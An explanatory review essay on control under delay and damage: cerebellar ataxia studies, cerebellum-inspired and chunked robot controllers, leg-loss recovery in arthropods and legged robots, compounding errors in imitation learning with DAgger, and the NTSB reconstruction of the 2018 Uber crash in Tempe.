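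To stop a fast reach on target, the muscles that brake the arm must act before it arrives. People with ataxia time this badly, but their slow movements are much less impaired. When a target jumps during a reach, they correct their aim about as well as other people. They often misjudge where their arm is after moving it quickly themselves, but not after someone else has moved it. Similarly, rabbits with damage to the cerebellum no longer learn to blink at a tone that warns of a puff of air, but they still blink at the puff.

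In all these comparisons, feedback control holds up better than prediction, so feedback tasks might simply be easier. Zimmet and her co-authors cite studies by Smith, Shadmehr and colleagues that help rule this out. In Huntington's disease, which mainly affects other parts of the brain, error correction fails early, but people can still learn to predict how their arm will respond. Together, the two diseases form a double dissociation, which supports the idea of separate systems but does not prove it.

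### Changing what patients see

Zimmet and colleagues first tested whether patients' visual feedback is intact. Eleven patients and eleven people of similar age sat with one arm in a robotic frame that let only the elbow move. A screen hid the arm and showed a white dot for the fingertip and a green dot to follow. The green dot's path combined 15 rhythms, which made it very hard to anticipate. In some trials the white dot moved 35% more than the finger, and in others 35% less. Both groups partly compensated, moving less in the first case and more in the second, by similar amounts on average. But the patients were less consistent, and the study could have missed a moderate difference between the groups because it had only eleven pairs.

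The team then fitted a simple control loop to the tracking data. In the best-fitting versions, patients received information about their hand 141 to 183 milliseconds late, and healthy people received it with no delay. Nerves can't carry signals instantly, so healthy people were probably acting on a prediction of where their hand was. Healthy people's results fit a loop with a Smith predictor, which makes this kind of prediction, and patients' results fit the same loop without one.

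But those fitted values don't explain the patients' tremor well. The correction strength k was between 2.5 and 2.8 per second, so kT for the patients was at most 0.48, less than a third of the limit of 1.57. A loop with a kT that low lags behind a moving target but barely oscillates. The tremor may come from stronger corrections than people make in this task, or from predictions that are wrong rather than missing.

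The last experiment started from the idea of a wrong prediction. According to an earlier theory, people with ataxia misjudge their arm's inertia, so they move it as if it were lighter or heavier than it is. The resulting error should grow with acceleration. Twelve patients therefore tried to bend the elbow by 30 degrees while the screen showed

dot's angle = elbow angle + kₐ × elbow acceleration.

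A negative kₐ puts the dot ahead of the hand while the arm is braking, so someone who tends to overshoot will stop sooner. If kₐ is −0.0025 and the arm is slowing by 400 degrees per second every second, the dot is 1 degree ahead. A positive kₐ has the opposite effect and suits people who stop short.

With the best setting for each patient, the first stop came closer to the target. The team found these settings by trying several and keeping the most successful, so part of the improvement could be luck. But luck wouldn't explain why the stopping point shifted steadily as the setting changed, in healthy people as well as patients, until the largest settings made some people pause halfway. The patients still swung around the target after the first stop, and the method was not designed to make their reaches less variable.

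The paper's summary describes the altered feedback as running ahead in time, but patients who overshot needed the setting that the paper describes as lagging. Compensating for delay therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Missing prediction or late prediction?

*Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* (Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, complicates the earlier findings. The group sent virtual reality headsets to 17 people with ataxia and 18 without. Participants followed a moving target by hand while the program added unpredictable jitter to the cursor. Their responses to the target showed how they planned movements, and their responses to the jitter showed how they corrected errors.

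The same simple description fitted both groups, although the team had expected patients to plan movements with a distorted model of the arm. The patients' planned movements started after 245 milliseconds, compared with 185 for the healthy participants. Their corrections were also slightly later (144 milliseconds compared with 123) and about a quarter weaker. The healthy participants' delay of 123 milliseconds doesn't contradict the delay of zero in the earlier study, because nobody can predict random jitter, however well they predict their own hand.

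Cao and colleagues suggest that the weaker corrections protect stability. In a simulation, raising the patients' correction strength to the healthy level made their tracking slightly worse. But even at that strength, kT would be about 0.19, far below the limit, so patients hardly needed this protection in this task.

Showing the next half second of the target's path reduced errors in both groups, though less in people with ataxia. For a designer, this kind of preview is a useful alternative to better prediction. A robot that receives its planned path early can start each movement in time, even if its controller is slow.

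### A cerebellum for a robot arm

In *A cerebellar based solution to the non-deterministic time delay problem* (2021), Abadía, Naveros and colleagues tried to give a robot the kind of timing that ataxia disrupts. They controlled six joints of a Baxter robot arm with a network of 62,040 simulated neurons arranged like the cerebellum. The neurons communicated in brief pulses, as real ones do.

The learning rule handles the delay. When an error signal arrives, the rule weakens the connections that were most active about 150 milliseconds earlier, because they probably contributed to the faulty command. With practice, the network learns to send each command early enough. About 70 of the 150 milliseconds cover computing and the robot's response, which leaves 80 for transmission.

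The arm repeatedly traced circles and more complex curves while the team increased the delay. They compared the network with a similar one whose learning ignored timing, and with a standard controller that responds to the size of the error and how fast it is changing:

| Controller | Delays tested | Average error in joint speed (radians per second) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with timed learning | 0 to 80 ms | 0.022 to 0.027 | Stable throughout |
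| Network without timed learning | 0 to 50 ms | 0.047 to 0.061 | Unstable above 10 to 20 ms |
| Standard controller | 0 to 50 ms | 0.092 to 0.099 | Unstable above 10 to 20 ms |

The team stopped testing the other two controllers at 50 milliseconds because the arm was becoming dangerous. The network with timed learning also worked over Wi-Fi, and over the internet from Madrid to a robot 360 kilometres away in Granada, where its errors were no larger than in the laboratory.

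The comparison between the two networks is good evidence that the timing of learning matters. The comparison with the standard controller is less fair, because that controller was apparently tuned for a loop with no added delay. Weaker corrections would have let it tolerate more delay but made it less accurate. In the cerebellar network, too, settings that tolerated longer delays produced larger errors. The arm also repeated the same two-second paths many times, so the network could learn the right commands in advance, which is easier than recovering from an unfamiliar push.

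### Robots that act without looking

Unlike people with ataxia, many recent robot policies have trouble correcting a movement while it is under way. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, explain why. A large policy that takes in images and instructions needs 50 to 300 milliseconds to produce an output, but the joint motors need a new target at least 50 times a second. Developers deal with this mismatch through action chunking, in which the policy plans 0.5 to 2 seconds of movement from a single observation and the robot carries out that chunk while the policy computes the next one.

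Chunking keeps the movement smooth, and fewer decisions give small errors fewer chances to compound. But the policy doesn't react to anything that happens during the chunk. A cup sliding at 20 centimetres per second will be 20 centimetres from its last observed position by the end of a one-second chunk. Only the motor controllers respond to a disturbance, and they hold the planned positions even if those positions no longer make sense.

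The next chunk also starts from an old image, so it may not join smoothly to the one before. Developers can smooth the transition in several ways, such as averaging overlapping plans, or fixing the movements the robot will make during the computation and planning only the rest. Even then, the robot can't respond immediately to the sliding cup.

Zhang and Deng propose adding a predictor modelled on the cerebellum. They offer all their proposals as hypotheses, and list these in decreasing order of confidence:

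- A slow predictor could test possible corrections before the robot moves. For example, if it forecasts that an object won't lift, the policy could tighten the grip first.
- A fast predictor could let the policy act on a forecast of the present instead of an old image. Zhang and Deng say that no current model is fast enough for this.
- The predictor could have few layers, each very wide, with only a small part active at once. This should make it fast and let it correct one forecast without disturbing others. They leave the exact design open.
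- Labels such as "thumb" or "wrist" on each joint and sensor could help what one robot learns transfer to another.

The second proposal faces the largest gap. Robot models that generate future video before acting take 0.3 to 1.2 seconds per chunk, and the largest takes up to 5 seconds, while the cerebellum responds within tens of milliseconds. But forecasting the arm's position instead of whole images might be enough to correct many movements, and engineers have long run Smith predictors inside control loops. The analogy is also uncertain because, as Zhang and Deng acknowledge, researchers still disagree about whether the cerebellum is mainly a predictor.

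### Fast reflexes and slow plans

Animals also cope with slow senses by dividing the work between them and faster ones. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which together carry more information but more slowly. The nerve that reports head movements has about 20,000 fairly thick fibres and helps steady the eyes within about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thin ones, and visual corrections to eye movements take about 100 milliseconds. As a result, a hand waved in front of a still head blurs at a much lower speed than a still hand seen while the head shakes.

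*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied how fast and slow pathways combine in steering. Four people used a wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. In some trials a motor jolted the wheel to imitate bumps, in others the trail changed direction, and in others both happened. When both happened, the error was close to the sum of the errors from each alone, which suggests that a fast reflex dealt with the bumps while slower planning dealt with the bends.

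The team's theory gives a lower limit on the worst error of a pathway with a net delay T (zero or more) that carries R bits per unit of time:

worst error ≥ T + 1/(2ᴿ − 1).

The first term is the cost of being late and the second the cost of being coarse. Suppose each extra unit of delay in a nerve buys one extra bit. Bumps come without warning, so the reflex pathway pays for its delay. Bends are visible well ahead, so the planning pathway pays only for being coarse. The combined errors are then:

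| Reflex pathway's delay | Planning pathway's delay | Total worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.13 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.07 |

In theory, a fast, coarse reflex combined with a slow, precise plan does better than any pair of identical pathways, and the structure of the two nerves fits this theory. The experiment supports it only in part. There were four participants, and the correlation between the combined error and the sum of the separate errors was 0.57, so the sum accounted for only about a third of the variation. The participants also sat still, whereas on a real mountain bike the bumps would shake the rider's head and make the bends harder to see.

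Robot designers already use a similar division. Zhang and Deng describe systems in which a large model interprets the task 7 to 10 times a second and a small one moves the robot 120 to 200 times a second. The workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more layers of this kind could make robots more flexible and robust. Under the steering theory, the fast layer should get only the few signals it needs, and the slow layer should get the detailed images. A robot that works in chunks has a fast layer too, but that layer only keeps the robot on its old plan. It would be more useful if it could respond to touch, for example by tightening the grip when an object slips.

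### Two limits that better design can't remove

Nakahira and colleagues also point out that feedback can't suppress every disturbance at once. If it reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies, it must amplify others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place raises the surface somewhere else. Let S(ω) be the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback, for a disturbance of frequency ω. For the delayed loop at the start of this section,

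∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0,

taken over all frequencies from zero upwards. Suppression makes the logarithm negative, so amplification elsewhere has to balance it. For a system that is unstable without feedback, the total is above zero, so the amplification outweighs the suppression.

With a delay of 0.1 seconds and k at 5 per second, feedback reduces a slow disturbance of one cycle every ten seconds to 13% of its original size, but increases a disturbance of 2.5 cycles per second to 147%. Doubling k reduces the slow disturbance to 6% and increases the fast one to 275%. Both settings are well within the stability limit, so a test with only slow disturbances would favour the stronger correction. An engineer needs to know which frequencies the robot will meet, and to place the amplification at those where disturbances are smallest. Early information is valuable partly because steering by a bend already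 in view isn't feedback, so it avoids this trade-off.

The other limit concerns controllers that are optimal in theory. A standard design combines the best possible estimate of a system's state with the best possible response to that estimate. A controller that responds to the true state is guaranteed to tolerate large errors in the strength of its motors. In 1978 the engineer John Doyle, later one of Nakahira's co-authors, proved that this guarantee is lost when the controller has to rely on an estimate, and that its safety margin can then be arbitrarily small.

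Doyle's example is an unstable system with two state variables. The designer chooses one number, q, for how much errors matter compared with effort, and another, σ, for how strong disturbances are compared with sensor noise. These determine the strength of the response, f = 2 + √(4 + q), and of the estimator's corrections, d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the motor is really m times as strong as the designer assumed, the system can be stable only if

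m < 1 + 1/(df).

When q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, so a motor just over 1% stronger than the design assumes makes the system unstable, even though the controller is optimal for the assumed motor.

Doyle showed that an optimal controller can be this fragile, not that every one is. A robot that relies on a forward model may be fragile too, because a heavier load, a worn joint or a slower network can make the model wrong. Engineers should therefore test such a robot with loads, motor strengths and delays that differ from those in its model, and measure how large each difference can be before the robot becomes unstable.

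## How do animals and robots keep moving after damage?

Losing a leg makes a robot's forward model wrong about almost every movement, while a worn joint makes it only slightly wrong. Many animals have to cope with losing legs. Harvestmen, long-legged relatives of spiders, shed legs to escape predators and never grow them back. *Rapid recovery of locomotor performance after leg loss in harvestmen* (Escalante, Badger and Elias, 2020) reports that 69% of the 399 harvestmen surveyed in a Costa Rican rainforest were missing at least one leg.

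### Walking with fewer legs

The team made other harvestmen shed one to three legs, with 21 to 24 animals in each group, and filmed them running away. Animals that lost one or both front legs ran as fast as before. Losing three legs cut speed by 40% and acceleration by 54%, and losing two on the same side also slowed the animals. Those missing three legs regained their acceleration within six hours and their speed within two days. The team counted speed as recovered once it no longer differed significantly from the original, so they could have missed a small lasting loss.

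Tarantulas adjust even faster. For *Unsupervised learning reveals rapid gait adaptation after leg loss and regrowth* (2025), Kane, Quinn and colleagues chilled five young tarantulas and glued two of each spider's legs to a card. The spiders then shed those legs. Tarantulas normally run by alternating between two groups of four legs, and both lost legs came from the same group. The spiders switched to new gaits at once, mostly alternating between two groups of three. They were slower that day, but no slower than spiders that had only been chilled, and their speed was normal the next day. However, they ran with their bodies turned 11 to 15 degrees away from the direction of travel, and they were less stable on most of the tests.

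Insects change their gaits too. When Owaki, Aonuma and colleagues removed both middle legs from crickets, the crickets began to trot, stepping with diagonal pairs of legs (*Leg amputation modifies coordinated activation of the middle leg muscles*, 2021). Stick insects with all six legs sometimes lift three at once, but *Effects of functional decoupling of a leg* notes that after losing a leg they almost always move fewer at a time.

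Animals can't always compensate fully for losing legs. Water striders with severe leg loss fall over while standing or as soon as they start to move, according to *Locomotory Behavior of Water Striders with Amputated Legs*. Cellar spiders may compensate only partly on slopes, since *Interactive effects of leg autotomy and incline on locomotor performance and kinematics* found that each stride took longer after they lost a leg.

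### Spare parts, substitutes and relearning

An injured animal might keep moving because it has spare parts, because different parts can do the same job, or because it learns to move in a new way.

*Networked buffering* defines redundancy, or having spare parts, as the coexistence of identical parts with identical functions. Parts with different structures can also do the same job, a useful property that biologists call degeneracy. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* describes a boat with two engines as redundant and one with sails and oars as degenerate.

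The difference matters when one cause can disable every copy of a part. Suppose each of a boat's two engines fails independently on 1% of trips. Both then fail on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of trips. If bad fuel also stops both engines on 0.5% of trips, the boat loses all power about fifty times as often. A third engine would hardly help because bad fuel would stop it too, but a pair of oars would still work.

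Harvestmen provide an example of degeneracy. They have eight legs but walk on six, and use the second pair to feel their way. After losing legs, some started walking on these sensory legs. The six ordinary walking legs are closer to spares for one another, although a front leg can't fully replace a back one.

If tarantulas have to relearn how to move after losing legs, recovery should take time and a second loss should be easier to handle. Kane and colleagues let their tarantulas regrow the missing legs and then shed them again. The spiders did no better the second time, and the team found no evidence of learning. With only five spiders, the team could have missed a small benefit.

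Fruit flies seem to learn to compensate for a lost leg. In *Recovery of locomotion after injury in Drosophila depends on proprioception* (2016), Isakov, Buchanan and colleagues found that flies missing a foreleg tended to turn away from the injured side, but that this bias faded over time. Mutant flies with poor proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement, recovered much less. Healing alone should have helped the mutants too, so normal flies probably use feedback from their remaining legs to rebalance their steps.

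A gait can also change without learning or any detection of the injury. The muscles that lift a cricket's two middle legs normally take turns contracting, but they contracted together after Owaki and colleagues removed both legs at the base. The team suggests that a nerve connection makes these muscles contract together by default, and that signals from sensors in the legs normally override it. If so, the new rhythm appears simply because those signals are missing.

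### A robot that works out what has changed

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a robot that infers the shape of its own body. The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot* describes how it works:

1. The robot moves at random and records how far its body tilts in two directions.
2. A program creates competing self-models, each a guess about the robot's body that would explain the tilts.
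3. The program finds the movement whose result the models disagree about most, and the robot performs it.
4. The program uses the result to improve the models, and repeats the process. The robot then uses the best model to work out how to walk.

The third step saves a lot of effort. Suppose the program has three models left and can choose between two movements:

| Self-model | Predicted tilt, movement A | Predicted tilt, movement B |
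|---|---|---|
| All legs work | 5° | 2° |
| A left leg is broken | 6° | 15° |
| A right leg is broken | 4° | −12° |

If the sensor is accurate to within a degree or two, movement A gives the program almost no information. A tilt of 14° after movement B would clearly indicate a broken left leg. Bongard explained to Scientific American why a robot such as a planetary rover should make as few test movements as possible: "It may damage itself further or fall off a cliff."

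Later systems reduce this risk further. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), the damaged robot keeps walking with its normal gait while a program compares its motion-sensor readings with those from simulations of different leg damage. The program represents each possible body as a string of ones and zeros, with a group of digits for each leg, and picks the body whose simulated readings best match the real ones.

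Once a robot has identified which legs still work, it can plan a new gait without physical trials. Farghdani and Chhabra (2025), in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, did this for a six-legged robot in under an hour. Their program first chooses the order of steps. An undamaged robot moves three legs at a time, but after losing one leg it moves at most two, and after losing two it moves one. This keeps at least three feet on the ground, as long as the robot has two working legs on each side. The program then adjusts 14 numbers, such as step length and where each foot lands, in a simulation of the damaged robot. Stick insects also move fewer legs at a time after losing one, but Farghdani and Chhabra base their rule on geometry, because the robot's centre of mass has to stay above the area between its supporting feet.

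According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), self-modelling can cope with very large changes to a robot's body but needs a lot of data. Methods that go straight to a new way of moving often depend on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulated one.

### Searching a map of gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a way for a robot to adapt to damage without diagnosing it first. The six-legged robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers describe its gait. That allows too many possible gaits to search by trial and error on a damaged robot, so the researchers prepared a map of promising ones in advance.

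The map sorts gaits by how much of the time each leg spends on the ground, with five possible values per leg, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A program fills them in like this:

1. It simulates some random gaits and records the speed and cell of each.
2. It keeps only the fastest gait in each cell.
3. It picks a stored gait at random, changes it slightly and simulates the result.
4. It stores the new gait if the gait's cell is empty or holds a slower one, then returns to step 3.

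Simulating 40 million gaits took about two weeks on one computer and produced a map of about 13,000 gaits. A search for the fastest gait would have discarded most of these, including the ones that hardly use a particular leg, which the robot needs if that leg breaks.

When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed. It then corrects the predictions for similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the correction after the first test is

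new prediction = old prediction + s × (measured speed − predicted speed),

where s is 1 for the gait just tested and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the map predicts 0.40 metres per second for gait A, 0.38 for a similar gait B (s = 0.8) and 0.30 for a very different gait C (s = 0.1). The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05. The prediction for B falls to 0.10, but C falls only to 0.265, so the robot tries C next. One failure has ruled out a whole family of gaits. The program also favours gaits it is unsure about, and it stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map. If C reaches 0.25, the search is over.

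The robot never learns what broke. It only needs to measure its own speed, which it does with a depth camera. These are the median speeds in metres per second, compared with those of a standard gait designed by hand:

| Damage | Standard gait | After adapting | Share of healthy speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
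| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |

Recovery took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials. Cully and colleagues say that their robots adapt in less than two minutes, which is usually true, but the slowest 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds. They also emphasise that the new gaits are three to seven times as fast as the standard one. The last column is a fairer measure of recovery, because the standard gait was not designed for a damaged robot. That column uses a healthy speed of 0.32, which the robot also found with its map.

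### Training on many random bodies

A robot that needs a minute of trials may fall before it finds a gait that works. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy that adapts while the robot is moving. They work for Skild AI, which sells the system.

Liu and colleagues train with domain randomization, which means varying the simulated body and world so that a policy can't rely on one setting. They generated about 100,000 different robots, with two or four legs and with or without wheels, and varied their joints, masses and motor settings widely. Other developers vary the mass or friction of one robot a little.

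A policy that has to control robots with different damage needs memory. Suppose one robot moves a foot 1 centimetre per unit of command and another only half a centimetre. To move the foot 10 centimetres, the first needs 10 units and the second 20. A policy that can't tell them apart has to send both the same command, perhaps 15 units, which is wrong for both. A policy with memory can send 10 units, detect that the foot moved only 5 centimetres, and double its next command.

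Most walking policies use only the last few hundred milliseconds of their history, while LocoFormer can use up to about 18 seconds. LocoFormer is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it processes its history in segments of 128 time steps. Each of its six layers extends its reach back by one segment, so it can use the current segment and the six before it, up to 128 × 7 = 896 steps. Its weights don't change while it adapts. In training, it often made several attempts with the same body, and its reward was summed over all of them, so an early fall could increase the total if it made later attempts better.

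The team tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. A score of 1 means that the robot made full progress towards its goal. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, was the hardest for LocoFormer:

| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
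| Recurrent network, same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer given the body's layout, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Specialist trained on each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A recurrent network compresses its whole past into one running summary. Its low score shows that training on random bodies isn't enough without a suitable network, but not that longer memory made the difference, because the two designs differ in other ways. Better evidence that long memory helps is that LocoFormer kept improving over several seconds when the team doubled the range of random variation used in training.

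The ten robots behind these scores were intact, so the evidence of recovery from damage comes from demonstrations on real hardware. When the team locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking again after 2 to 3 seconds. When they cut off the robot's lower legs, it first stepped on the spot, then swung its thighs widely and moved forward. The paper reports that this took 7 to 8 seconds in the text but tens of seconds in a caption. In another test, where the robot had to balance on its hind legs, it fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

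Liu and colleagues don't give success rates for these demonstrations, so we can't tell how often the robot fails to recover. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) reports that, after the same cut, the robot flipped over when run by a controller trained for a single robot. The comparison would be more informative if that controller had also been trained with damage.

### When a motor suddenly loses power

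Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a specialist of that kind in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*. Their four-legged robot, Kyon, weighs 68 kilograms, so it can't recover with the quick, light steps that smaller robots use. In each simulated run, one of its 12 motors weakened at a random moment. At first the motor kept a quarter of its strength, and the team reduced this to zero as the policy improved.

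During training, a second network receives information about which motor has failed and scores the control policy's performance. The policy never receives this information directly, but learns to reconstruct the second network's internal summary from the robot's own sensors. The policy also controls how fast the robot steps.

Three sensor readings, taken 20 milliseconds apart, were enough. Adding the second reading helped most, and further readings added little. LocoFormer's memory is hundreds of times longer, but its task is different. A joint stops following commands almost immediately when its motor loses power, whereas a controller may need several seconds of movement to learn how an unfamiliar body works.

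Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot often responded by walking on three legs. After a hip failure, the damaged leg could still help with balance. In simulation, the robot handled a failure while climbing stairs and on a 13-degree ramp, but it was given measurements of the ground around its feet. The real Kyon had no system for sensing terrain, so the team tested it only on flat ground, where it kept walking after a rear knee lost power. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers a more severe failure, in which a smaller robot, the Unitree Go2, loses both hind legs and has to drag its body along.

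### Animal studies or large-scale simulation?

*Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* describes an older system that borrows most clearly from animals, because its rules for coordinating legs come from experiments on insects. The controller can handle the loss of up to two legs, in most cases with its ordinary rules. Only the loss of a middle leg required a new rule, which links the front and hind legs and depends on the load on the middle leg. Biologists had already proposed such a link in insects.

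Cully and colleagues compare their robot with animals that try a few very different solutions after an injury, but say that animals don't use the robot's algorithm. The tarantulas changed gait without any apparent trial and error. Most of the algorithm's success seems to come from simulation. When Cully and colleagues removed the map and searched all 36 numbers directly with the same kind of statistical method, they found no working gait. LocoFormer draws even less on biology. The LocoFormer paper mentions animals that adapt to amputation, but the method combines simulated practice with a network design from language modelling.

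Training with simulated faults may still prepare a robot for damage before it is injured, as evolution has prepared spiders. In the wild, 5 to 40% of spiders are missing a leg, so natural selection has had many chances to favour nervous systems that cope with the loss.

Engineers could also adapt the biologists' experiments to robots. They could repair a robot and damage it again, as Kane and colleagues did with their spiders, or disable its joint sensors to see whether recovery depends on them. To find out whether rules based on insects still add anything, they could compare Walknet with a trained policy on the same robot, with the same sensors and the same missing legs.

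### What robustness costs

Robots spend most of their time undamaged, so a policy that copes with faults is a poor bargain if it walks badly the rest of the time. You, Shamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation*, measured this cost in simulation. They trained policies with and without faults, then tested each on healthy robots and on robots with two weak or dead motors. The scores are total rewards:

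| Policy | Healthy robot | Faulty robot | Faulty robots that stayed upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, trained without faults | 33.9 | 16.9 | 69% |
| Standard network, trained with faults | 24.9 | 20.0 | 88% |
| Network structured like the body, trained with faults | 27.2 | 22.4 | 94% |

Training with faults prevented many falls, but it cost the standard network about a quarter of its score on a healthy robot. Its error in following speed commands rose from 0.05 to 0.31. If a robot is faulty for a fraction f of its working time, the two standard policies earn the same average score when

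33.9(1 − f) + 16.9f = 24.9(1 − f) + 20.0f,

which gives f = 0.74. By score alone, training with faults is worthwhile only if the robot spends about three-quarters of its time with faults. The third network groups the joints into legs and a trunk, and it lowers the break-even point to 55%. These figures leave out the price of a broken robot, and one expensive fall could reverse the conclusion. The cost might also shrink with longer training, because every policy had the same amount of practice and those trained with faults spent only 30% of it on healthy robots.

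LocoFormer loses less on an intact robot, scoring 0.96 where specialists average 0.99, but training it took 500 times as much computation as training a specialist. Its developers point out that this is little computation per robot if one policy serves thousands of designs. A company with a single design would need all of that computation to get a policy slightly worse than a specialist on an intact robot.

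A robot can also use the policy that works best when it is undamaged and switch when something breaks, but it must detect the fault in time. Cully and colleagues' robot detects damage by a drop in speed, so it gives up no performance before then. A light robot on level ground may be able to spend a minute experimenting after damage, but a 68-kilogram robot that loses a knee motor on a staircase needs a policy that can already handle the failure.

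## How does a perception error become a control failure?

A robot's wrong step changes what its camera records next. If the robot's training didn't cover the new situation, it is more likely to make another mistake. Mistakes can build up this way even without the feedback delay that causes growing swings.

### Why small mistakes add up

The effect is easiest to calculate for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert such as a human driver. The training data contain only situations the expert encountered, and a good driver rarely gets into trouble. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the policy's total error can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

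Suppose the policy errs on a fraction e of steps in the situations the expert meets, the task has T steps, and no step can cost more than 1. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 0.001 × 100² = 10.

The square arises when a single mistake makes the policy get every later step wrong. A mistake on the first step then spoils 100 steps, a mistake on the second spoils 99, and so on. Each of these mistakes has a probability of about 0.001, so the expected number of wrong steps is roughly 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5. Doubling the length of the task raises this number to about 20.

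A policy that has also learned what to do after its own mistakes has a better guarantee. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it as

extra cost ≤ u × eT,

where u is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert took over straight afterwards. If the expert could recover at once, u is 1 and the limit is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, a hundred times lower than before. If a wrong action can't be undone, as when a car goes over a cliff, u may be as high as 100, and the limit is 10 again. The two limits also measure e differently. In the second, e is the error rate in the situations the policy gets itself into, which may be harder to learn. The hundredfold improvement is therefore a best case.

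### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's training method is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a policy on the expert's actions.
2. The policy performs the task, and the program records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and returns to step 2.

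After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in a separate test.

One test of DAgger used the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, with a track that floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. A policy trained only on a person's driving didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

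In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck up against obstacles, where the expert had never been. Policies trained with DAgger got stuck too, but they learned how to get free from the expert's corrections.

The benefit was much smaller for reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Each guess affected only a small part of the information used for the next one, so errors had less opportunity to compound.

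DAgger requires an expert who can say what to do in situations the expert would have avoided. It also requires letting a half-trained policy make mistakes, which is harmless in a game but not on a public road.

### Tempe: an object with no past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

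| Seconds before impact | System's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
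| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software kept changing its label for her. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Without those positions, it couldn't tell that she was moving sideways. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

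The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, to check for a false alarm or let the employee take over. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second, slowing from 43.2 to 40.5 mph because it was already preparing for a turn. The system then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision.

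The lost positions probably did more harm than the one-second pause, though the pause has had a lot of attention. Between the first detection and the emergency, the car travelled nearly 90 metres, about four times what it needed to stop from 44 mph with full braking. By the time the pause began, only about 22 metres remained. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within that limit would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have fallen to the low twenties. Slowing would also have given the pedestrian slightly more time to get out of the way.

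The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had turned it off because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With the system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

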